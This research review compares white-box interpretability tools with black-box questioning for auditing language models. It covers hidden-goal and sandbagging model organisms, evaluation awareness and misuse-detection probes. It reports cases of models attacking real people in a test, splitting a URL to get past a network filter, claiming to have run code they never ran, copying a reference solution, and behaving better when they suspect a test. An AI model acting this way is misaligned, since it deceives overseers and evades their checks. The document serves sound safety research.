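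Potts argues that training thousands or even millions of small supervised models is often cheaper than training one large SAE, and estimates that reproducing the training of the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, excluding the cost of producing and storing the activations. This cost matters most to anyone who needs SAEs for a new model. Beating a single hurried probe doesn't show that an SAE was worth the money, which is one reason to compare methods at equal budgets.

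### When nobody tunes the complex tool

Negative studies can make the same mistakes in reverse. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned their simple methods themselves but ran the neural networks with the settings from the original papers. They had a reasonable defence, since they used the same data and the original researchers had reported those settings as the best, but the tuning was still unequal.

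*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that a saliency method's result on the random-weights test depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, but it passed on tasks designed so that different models should attend to different objects.

Cost creates a similar problem, because most critics cannot afford to train large SAEs and have to test whatever is available. Fashion may matter too. Potts thinks interpretability researchers adopted SAEs without much evidence, ignored most early criticism, and then abruptly turned against SAEs once influential insiders voiced doubts. If negative results are now easier to publish, researchers may have less reason to look for settings that would favor the complex tool.

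Such a search made a large difference on AxBench, where Jørgensen and Hansen raised SAEs' scores with better labels and features. They also tried 20 strengths for each feature, but avoided the best-of-20 bias described above by choosing the strength on some answers and scoring it on others. They held out one of the two layers and four of the 11 forums while tuning the rest of their method. Prompting still scored higher overall, even without such a search. Under-tuning therefore explains much of the original gap between SAEs and LoRA on AxBench, but not why SAEs lost to prompting.

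## When does access to the internals beat questioning the model?

Questioning works well when a model can accurately report the reasons for its behavior and does so. The case for white-box tools is that a model may hide those reasons, be unable to report them, or behave differently when its input looks like a test.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) that access to the internals can help when a model has a secret goal and always denies it, because the model's output may contain nothing for a monitor to find. As an illustration, its researchers trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having a hidden goal unless given a password. The model kept denying it under pressure. But the word appears in the output, so someone who compared enough of the model's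 physics answers with its other answers could probably find it without the password or the weights.

Released models also give accounts that don't match what they do. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Asking the model was therefore a poor way to predict what it would do. Rerunning the situation, which is also a black-box method, worked much better.

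### When the model suspects a test

Rerunning a situation is less informative if the model behaves differently in tests. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

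Written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

The 96% figure comes from runs that were tests. It doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 would think the same in ordinary use, or whether the thought changed its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment which suggests that such thoughts can change behaviour a great deal. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57%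 to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a model could score well on a test simply because it recognised the test.

Anthropic has tried to use a model's internals to measure whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored whether this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The judge concluded that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested almost never identified what had caused a behaviour, which is another reason for caution.

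These are good reasons to want something better than questioning, but they don't show that white-box tools are better. Showing that requires a comparison in which both methods have the same evidence from the model's answers.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compares access to a model's internals with questioning the model. It uses 720 copies of Google's small Gemma-2-2B, each fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions by its own hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. For example, a two-fact rule might accept a red car only if it has more than 200 horsepower, and a blue car only if it has less than 150.

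The researchers also controlled what the models said about their decisions. They trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give no reason, and a third to confidently cite facts that played no part in the rule.

GPT-5.1 then wrote a rule based on ten randomly chosen cases and the model's decisions in them, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 new cases. Each method added one kind of evidence about the same ten cases. The black-box method was prefilling, in which the researchers started the model's reply with its decision and the word "because" and let the model continue.

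This design deals with a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to uncover a hidden rule that the model would have stated if asked. The audit succeeds, and the SAE gets the credit, although it added nothing that a question wouldn't have. Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

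Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the set of examples, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. Otherwise, the limit that I places on the tool's benefit is loose. It allows a gain of five percentage points when I is only 0.005, which is less than a hundredth of a bit, so researchers can't use it to predict how much a tool will help in practice.

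The table shows the percentage of new cases that the investigator predicted correctly. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly two points either way.

| Evidence added to the ten cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation (prefilling) | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
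| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Nearest words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would shift if the numbers representing one of the facts changed slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, also gives each fact a score. Circuit tracing follows chains of features through the model to its answer.

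In the column for true explanations, asking the model for its reasons gained 8.8 points over the bare examples, while relevance patching gained 6.4. Without that comparison, the confounder would make relevance patching look like a clear success for white-box access. When the explanations were false, the investigator did slightly worse after asking and named irrelevant facts more often than chance. Relevance patching and gradients kept most of their advantage when explanations were missing or false. The logit lens, the SAE and the other readouts gave no reliable benefit in any of the three columns.

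### Why gradients helped and other readouts did not

Zhong and colleagues examined each tool's importance scores for five of the facts in the car scenario. They measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which fact it was, and how much more depended on whether the hidden rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the identity of the fact explained 3% of the variation and its role in the rule explained a further 56%. For the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%. For instance, the logit lens mostly showed that the model was reading about colour, whether or not colour affected the decision. The two factors explained almost none of the variation in the SAE's scores, which were weighted by gradients.

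The researchers conclude that gradients track the computation behind a decision, while most other readouts track how the model represents the task. None of Karvonen and colleagues' three tools was gradient-based, so a gradient-based method would be an obvious one to try next on unplanted behaviour.

However, Pando suits gradients unusually well, because everything that matters to the decision is a labelled fact in the prompt and the investigator mainly has to work out which facts matter. Gradients would be less obviously useful for finding a hidden aim that no particular words in the prompt trigger. The narrow training may also have reduced the models' ability to explain themselves, which would weaken the black-box baseline for models that weren't trained to give explanations.

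Another of the study's baselines makes the white-box gain look smaller. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and let them vote on each new case, using no language model and nothing from inside the target. It scored 77.1% with no explanations, 76.3% with true ones and 78.5% with false ones, which is better than ordinary gradients in two of the three settings and almost level with relevance patching in the last. A real auditor wouldn't know that the rule was a decision tree, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that the investigator could have got more from the examples. Relevance patching had a clearer lead at identifying which facts the rule used.

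The gain also depended on the number of examples and the difficulty of the rule. With three examples, relevance patching scored about ten points higher than the examples alone when explanations were missing or false, and this lead shrank as examples were added. With four-fact rules, every method in the table scored between 57% and 61%. The share of "yes" decisions ranged from 40% to 60%, so always giving the more common answer could have done nearly as well.

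Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. It tested 78 variants, including ones that used SAE features and attention weights. The best improved on relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no new source of information.

### Models that pretend to be weaker

Unlike Pando's models, those in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) were built to adapt their behaviour to defeat an auditor. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In the game, organised mainly by AISI, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

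Two of the models were sandbaggers, both made from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual indentation. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had tried to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model that was underperforming.

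In its first 160 person-hours, the blue team could question the models and read their activations but not train them. It judged only one of the five correctly. It accused all three innocent models and cleared Cedar, one of the two guilty ones, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, since it was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems where Oak was not.

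Black-box testing failed because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a genuinely weaker model. The blue team tried prompts that might bring out hidden ability, along with irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for unusual improvements. Cedar improved less than some models that weren't sandbagging. Persona sampling, one of the best tools on AuditBench, didn't help either, because the sandbagging models produced incriminating outputs no more often than the others.

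Linear probes did better. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. Cedar's scores were clearly elevated across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and Maple's scores looked high against the small set of ordinary conversations that the team used for comparison. Maple's false alarm disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The probe didn't work at all on Oak, since its score didn't rise when the team told Oak to underperform. Because these signs conflicted, the blue team gave the probes little weight and missed Cedar.

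Reading activations would have caught a sandbagger that questioning missed. But this was only one model, and the rules of the game favoured white-box tools, because the red team could train its models directly against black-box detectors but not against white-box ones.

Taylor and colleagues also tried SAEs after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were prominent in the two sandbagging models. But on the same tasks, the most active feature in unaltered Llama 3.3 70B was labeled as refusing an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who saw that might well have wrongly concluded that the model was sandbagging.

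### Training a model to find out what it can do

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. One example should teach a weak model little, but it may be enough to make a strong model stop sandbagging. Cedar's scores jumped, roughly in proportion to how much it had been underperforming, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

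The team still judged only two of the five models correctly. It cleared Maple, but also cleared Oak because it ran out of time to train on tasks that involve tools. When the researchers did this training afterwards, Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed it. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the training gain overstated how much Oak had been hiding.

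Training also caused false alarms. Training on one worked solution raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by ten points, though Baobab was not sandbagging, and the trusted Llama 3.1 8B gained as much on some reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly for removing sandbagging, since a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. They warn that their password-controlled models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. They could not estimate error rates because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game.

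Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training more directly as a test. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small random share of the trainable weights, typically between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

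recovered share = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

The researchers trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten black-box attacks, based on prefilling and personas, did not distinguish these models from controls, but limited training did. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, which is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour, but zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

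The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before using this method. Other researchers had already found Qwen's false claims with a large automated search for prompts, so black-box testing could also find them if the search is large enough. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Comparing weights or comparing outputs

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) compares two ways of doing this on AuditBench's models, one using the weights and the other using the models' outputs.

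The weight-based method starts with the change ΔW that fine-tuning made to each matrix of weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The method keeps only the first and strongest part and adds it back to the original model. The hope is that this part contains the planted behaviour and that the weaker ones contain the training against confession. For example, if the sizes σ are 10, 3 and 1, the first part accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the sum of their squares. Removing the rest changes the matrix only slightly, but might remove the model's reluctance to confess.

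In a forum post on the method, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, researchers asked each trimmed model 15 questions designed to draw out a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the behaviour from the answers. GPT-5 identified the behaviour in 85–98% of the models trained on synthetic documents (SDF), but only 18–38% of those trained on example conversations (TD), which is no better than ordinary questioning. The high figures are not strictly comparable with AuditBench's, because AuditBench used a weaker investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5.

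Sheshadri and colleagues also found SDF models easier to audit. Removing the training against confession can at best restore a model's earlier willingness to confess, and TD models had little willingness to begin with. The method also depends on one change being dominant. On Marks and colleagues' model, which had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, keeping only the first part revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three parts revealed three.

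The output-based method, adversarial decoding, compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the differences. This can bring out words that the fine-tuned model would otherwise almost never produce. The ICML study reports that adversarial decoding matched the weight-based method's performance. It also worked when the reference was a model given a safety prompt instead of the original model. The study classes the method as black-box, but an ordinary chat window doesn't provide the token probabilities it needs.

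Neither method was clearly more accurate, but the output-based method can be used in more situations. The weight-based method still relies on questioning, because its edit only makes the model more willing to answer.

### What real audits have to work with

Access to the internals has helped mainly when the model's own account was missing or false and the tool measured something closely tied to the behaviour. Mythos 5's unreliable justifications suggest that real audits often meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because an auditor usually doesn't know in advance what to measure. Pando's investigator, by contrast, knew the answer lay in a few labelled facts, and the sandbagging team knew it was looking for deception.

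White-box tools also had an advantage when evidence was scarce. A developer can usually sample its own model thousands of times, which should reduce advantages like the one relevance patching had with three examples. Sampling is a weaker substitute for white-box access when each run is a long and expensive task, or when the model recognises the test every time and so repeats the same misleading behaviour. None of these comparisons tested white-box tools on a model that behaved well because it suspected a test, although such models are one of the main reasons for wanting these tools.

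Comparing weights works best after narrow training, so it is less suited to a developer's main training, which is broad. It fits better when a company checks a small add-on that someone else trained for an open model, a use the forum post suggests.

Outside auditors may be unable to question a model or inspect its internals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they had neither kind of access for the review. Anthropic later announced wider access for evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

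## Which of these tools do developers use on their own models?

At least two developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, routinely read their own models' activations. Both use probes to detect people trying to misuse their models, and Anthropic also uses steering, SAEs and NLAs to assess new models before release. The evidence is much stronger for misuse probes, because experts can label prompts as harmful or harmless and researchers can score the probes against those labels. Nobody can label a model's unstated suspicions, so researchers can't score the pre-release tools' readings of them in the same way.

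### Probes on live traffic

To stop people using its model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, a developer could have a second language model check every conversation. If the second model were as capable as the first, this might double the computation. A probe needs far less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

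In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used their findings when it added such probes to Gemini. The researchers trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only fairly short prompts and conversations. Because Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens, they also tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code.

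The plain linear probe failed this test almost completely. It scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ_t w · h_t

Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1 (these numbers are invented). In a 60-token prompt, the average score is about 8.2, which is clearly high enough to flag. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −1, almost exactly what it would be without the request.

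| Classifier | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised as stories | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
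| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare.

The attention-pooled probe extends the one that removed most of the SAEs' apparent lead on long texts in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. On prompts this long, it still missed 88% of attacks, probably because hundreds of thousands of small weights on harmless tokens add up. The researchers chose the rolling attention probe for further tests. It passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

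Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they give harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. One variant, which added up 20 such maxima, raised a false alarm on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Choosing a better probe design reduced error more than repeating the training and keeping the best run. A typical run of the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, against 6.4% for the plain linear probe. Picking the best of 100 runs on validation data lowered the error by only 0.8 points on average. More training data was an alternative to a new design. An attention-pooled probe trained on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much.

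In Kramár and colleagues' results, a variant of the rolling probe scored 2.50%, slightly behind Flash and Pro and ahead only of Flash-Lite, although they write that it outperformed every language model they tried. The uncertainty is too wide to rank the best classifiers reliably, but the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

The two kinds of classifier also work well together. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model:

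- score ≤ τ₁: allow the prompt
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask the language model
- score ≥ τ₂: flag the prompt

A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars again mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. However, the rolling probe missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories and Flash missed 21%, and the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

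### Judging an answer before it is finished

Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons checks the model's answer as well as the user's request. Its probe has to score each token as the model writes it, but the training labels apply only to whole conversations. If the same harmless opening sometimes leads to a harmful answer and sometimes doesn't, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for the opening towards 50%, even though the probe should classify it as harmless.

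Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the training. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time to get z̄_t, and weight the loss at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions that the probe already scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which suits a system where a single alarm ends the answer. More jailbreaks succeeded when the researchers left out either change or when the probe read fewer layers.

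The improved probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 conversations from earlier attempts to break the safeguards. It did better than the smaller of two language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless science questions more often. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two language models. The language models' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe could catch attacks that they missed. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

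In the production version, the probe runs on every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. This version uses 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's earlier safeguards, compared with 27.8% for a cascade of two language models. The first language model accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute lowers the total from 27.8% to 6.4%, and passing on about 5.5% of conversations instead of about 10% lowers it to 3.5%.

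The gain in security is less certain. People paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade of two language models. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding one is consistent with the two systems being equally secure. The new system also refused slightly more ordinary traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

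None of the classifiers in these two comparisons used SAE features. This is unsurprising at Google DeepMind, whose own tests in 2025 had found SAE probes worse at recognising harmful requests. Developers can also build a cascade without using activations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cascade begins with a fast classifier that checks whether the topic is biology.

### Looking inside a model before release

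Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe in detail how it uses white-box tools to assess them before release. Its choice of tools has changed quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that for Claude Opus 4.6 it had "experimented with" activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace chains of features through a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers and used gradients to find the features that mattered most to a behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

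By June 2026, the NLA was the main tool developers used on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, describes a search in stages. During most of the later part of training, simple probes that took little compute checked every transcript for dishonesty, cheating, emotions and awareness of being tested. Claude grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the most worrying ones. An investigator agent then used an NLA, a more complex tool, to look more closely for places where the model's activations did not match its stated reasoning.

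Much of what this turned up was visible without the NLA. In one test, Mythos 5 was not allowed to use the internet directly, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and then it split a web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The NLA described "a deliberate partial-URL hack", but the trick was also visible in the command itself. In another test, Mythos 5 described an image in detail when there was only a placeholder. In both cases, the NLA added evidence that the model knew what it was doing, which the transcript alone leaves open.

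A third case depends much more on the NLA. Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but stopped after one search. The NLA's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although a counter showed 2.43 million left. This could explain the early stop, but it could also be one of the false details the NLA sometimes generates. A simple check would be to change the counter and rerun the task, but Anthropic describes no such experiment.

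The probes also did not always find what they were named for. A probe for "feeling bored" led researchers to a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution from the project's history and presented a clean result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, applies the same kind of investigator mostly to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In one, the model had no way to run code but told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's output described the passage as fabricated. Again, the transcript alone showed that the claim was false, and the tool helped only to judge whether the falsehood was deliberate. To check whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, Anthropic relied on a light black-box review of 500 transcripts.

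Anthropic does not rely heavily on these readings. It warns that NLAs can hallucinate and that a description shows at most that the model associates its situation with a concept. It also concluded that none of the patterns found in Mythos 5.1 pointed to serious misalignment. The best-supported practical success is the earlier case described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to English prompts. The researchers could check the faulty training data themselves, so they did not have to trust the NLA.

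### Steering away the suspicion of a test

Anthropic also uses steering to estimate how a model would act if it did not suspect a test, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active when researchers tried to trick the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

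Anthropic found a similar, modest effect in Opus 4.6, mainly a greater willingness to help with misuse. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or wondering about a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real life. thezvi says it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

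The experiment on Mythos 5 had better controls. Researchers subtracted three vectors related to testing, one at a time, in 200 scenarios chosen because they often led the model to mention being tested. For comparison, they also subtracted five irrelevant vectors, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

Only one of the three vectors clearly reduced the model's talk of testing and increased its misbehaviour. That vector was made from descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched. Some irrelevant vectors changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. Anthropic also acknowledges that its vectors may capture other things, such as how friendly and conversational the model is.

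Anthropic is nevertheless fairly confident that it can detect major problems in Mythos 5, and one of its four reasons is that steering generally had a limited effect. The other reasons include realistic test data from inside the company and its experience with earlier models after release. Anthropic reached a similar view of Claude Sonnet 5, whose activations largely distinguished tests from real use but whose behaviour seemed only modestly affected. However, a small effect on behaviour is weak reassurance if steering removes only part of the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about testing, but thezvi reports that it had little effect on the awareness the model did not voice.

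### Several tools on the same production model

The Mythos 5 system card comes closest to a direct comparison of complex and simple tools on a production model. One part covers "grader awareness", the model's belief during training that something will score its work. Researchers applied an NLA to 50 random tokens per transcript, from a somewhat different version of the model. They found this awareness mostly in programming tasks where a model could more easily win points by pleasing the grader.

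They then tried three other methods:

- Simple probes, made by contrasting sentences such as "The Assistant is writing code" with versions that mention grading, broadly agreed with the NLA.
- SAEs did not work at all. Anthropic suspects that they lacked the right features or that its way of labelling features was inadequate.
- A black-box monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts, but it found the same increase over the course of training.

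The simple probe did better than the SAE here, but the researchers used it to confirm something they had already found with the NLA. The monitor's lower count is also hard to interpret, because the monitor may have missed silent awareness or the NLA may have reported awareness that was not there.

The same study also compares steering with editing the training prompts. Steering against grader awareness reduced certain habits of presentation, such as making a show of following the user's instructions, and lowered the model's reward. Making the prompts look more like real use had both effects too, but only modestly reduced the grader awareness measured by the NLA. Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts also drive these habits. Editing the prompts may be enough for someone who only wants to get rid of the habits.

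In a second comparison, researchers used three methods to score each transcript for the model's awareness of being tested. They averaged three contrastive probes, counted how often NLA descriptions of 300 tokens mentioned a test, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three scores were higher for tests than for real programming sessions within the company, and higher for more suspicious scenarios.

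The three methods agreed only weakly. They disagreed most on tests built from real sessions, where the probes gave scores close to those for genuine use, while the NLA and the model's own answers gave much higher scores. Anthropic cannot tell whether the methods detect different kinds of awareness or whether some are wrong.

The known labels show only whether a transcript was a test, not whether the model suspected it was one. A tool could tell tests from other transcripts by their subject matter, for example if tests more often involve weapons, even if the model suspects nothing. Asking the model may create a suspicion that was not there before. Still, the least resource-intensive of the three methods passed the same basic checks as the NLA.

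Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test seemed to shape its choices in 43% of transcripts. This is higher than the figures cheema reports for earlier models: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The trend could be meaningful even if the percentages are wrong, provided that the method makes similar errors on each model.

### Why there are so few comparisons

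The main obstacle is that a production model comes with no record of its hidden motives. Misuse detection avoids this problem because experts can judge the relevant property from the text. Ordinary tests reveal so little about unspoken suspicion that Anthropic may have a good reason to use NLAs to investigate it, even if nobody has shown that they work well. But a tool adopted for that reason did not have to outperform an alternative first.

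Outsiders cannot fill the gap because they don't have access to the models' activations. They can only assess what the developer publishes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* does this, and objects that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model they test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection also applies to the work on Mythos 5, where the investigator, the judge and the NLA were all built from Claude.

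Open models are an imperfect substitute. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets and found that attention-pooled probes did very well when the training and test data were similar. Those results alone gave little reason to expect the same type of probe to miss 88% of attacks in very long prompts.

A developer could still run useful comparisons without knowing a model's motives. It could give the same investigator the same transcripts with and without an NLA, and have people check how many real problems the investigator found in each case. Anthropic's accounts of Mythos 5 and 5.1 describe what the investigator found with the NLA, but not what it would have found from the transcripts alone.

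## How should a testbed be built so that its results carry over?

Most comparisons of tools will probably keep using open models with planted behaviours. Which tools look good in these comparisons depends partly on how researchers train the models, which baselines they choose, and which models they use to develop their tools.

### Damage from planting a behaviour

Researchers who build a model organism have mostly checked that it shows the planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that they should also check what else the training changed. They propose three criteria:

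- The model shows the behaviour when its trigger is present, and not otherwise.
- It keeps the original model's abilities. They measure knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and conversation with MT-Bench, where a language model grades chat answers.
- Its reasoning and activations look natural. For activations, they use the Patchscope test of Minder and colleagues and count how many of the decoded words relate to the planted subject.

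To measure how natural the reasoning is, they show a judge some worked maths problems from the altered model and the original, then ask which model wrote a new one:

naturalness = 2 × (1 − judge's accuracy), up to a maximum of 1

Naturalness is 100% if the judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0% if the judge is always right.

They applied these criteria to 80 of the Pando models, which make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. On average, the models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat score, and their reasoning was only 46.7% natural, which means the judge was right about 77% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train new models on the same 80 rules, requiring each to follow its rule at least 95% of the time. The new models kept about 94% of the chat score and their reasoning was about 88% natural, so most of the damage was avoidable.

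Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from June 2026, reports similar problems elsewhere. AuditBench's synthetic documents describe a fictional AI, PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus. The smaller Qwen versions of the models trained on these documents mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although none of the prompts were about either. One model, given only the words "Imagine a world", discussed how opaque PRISM-4 was.

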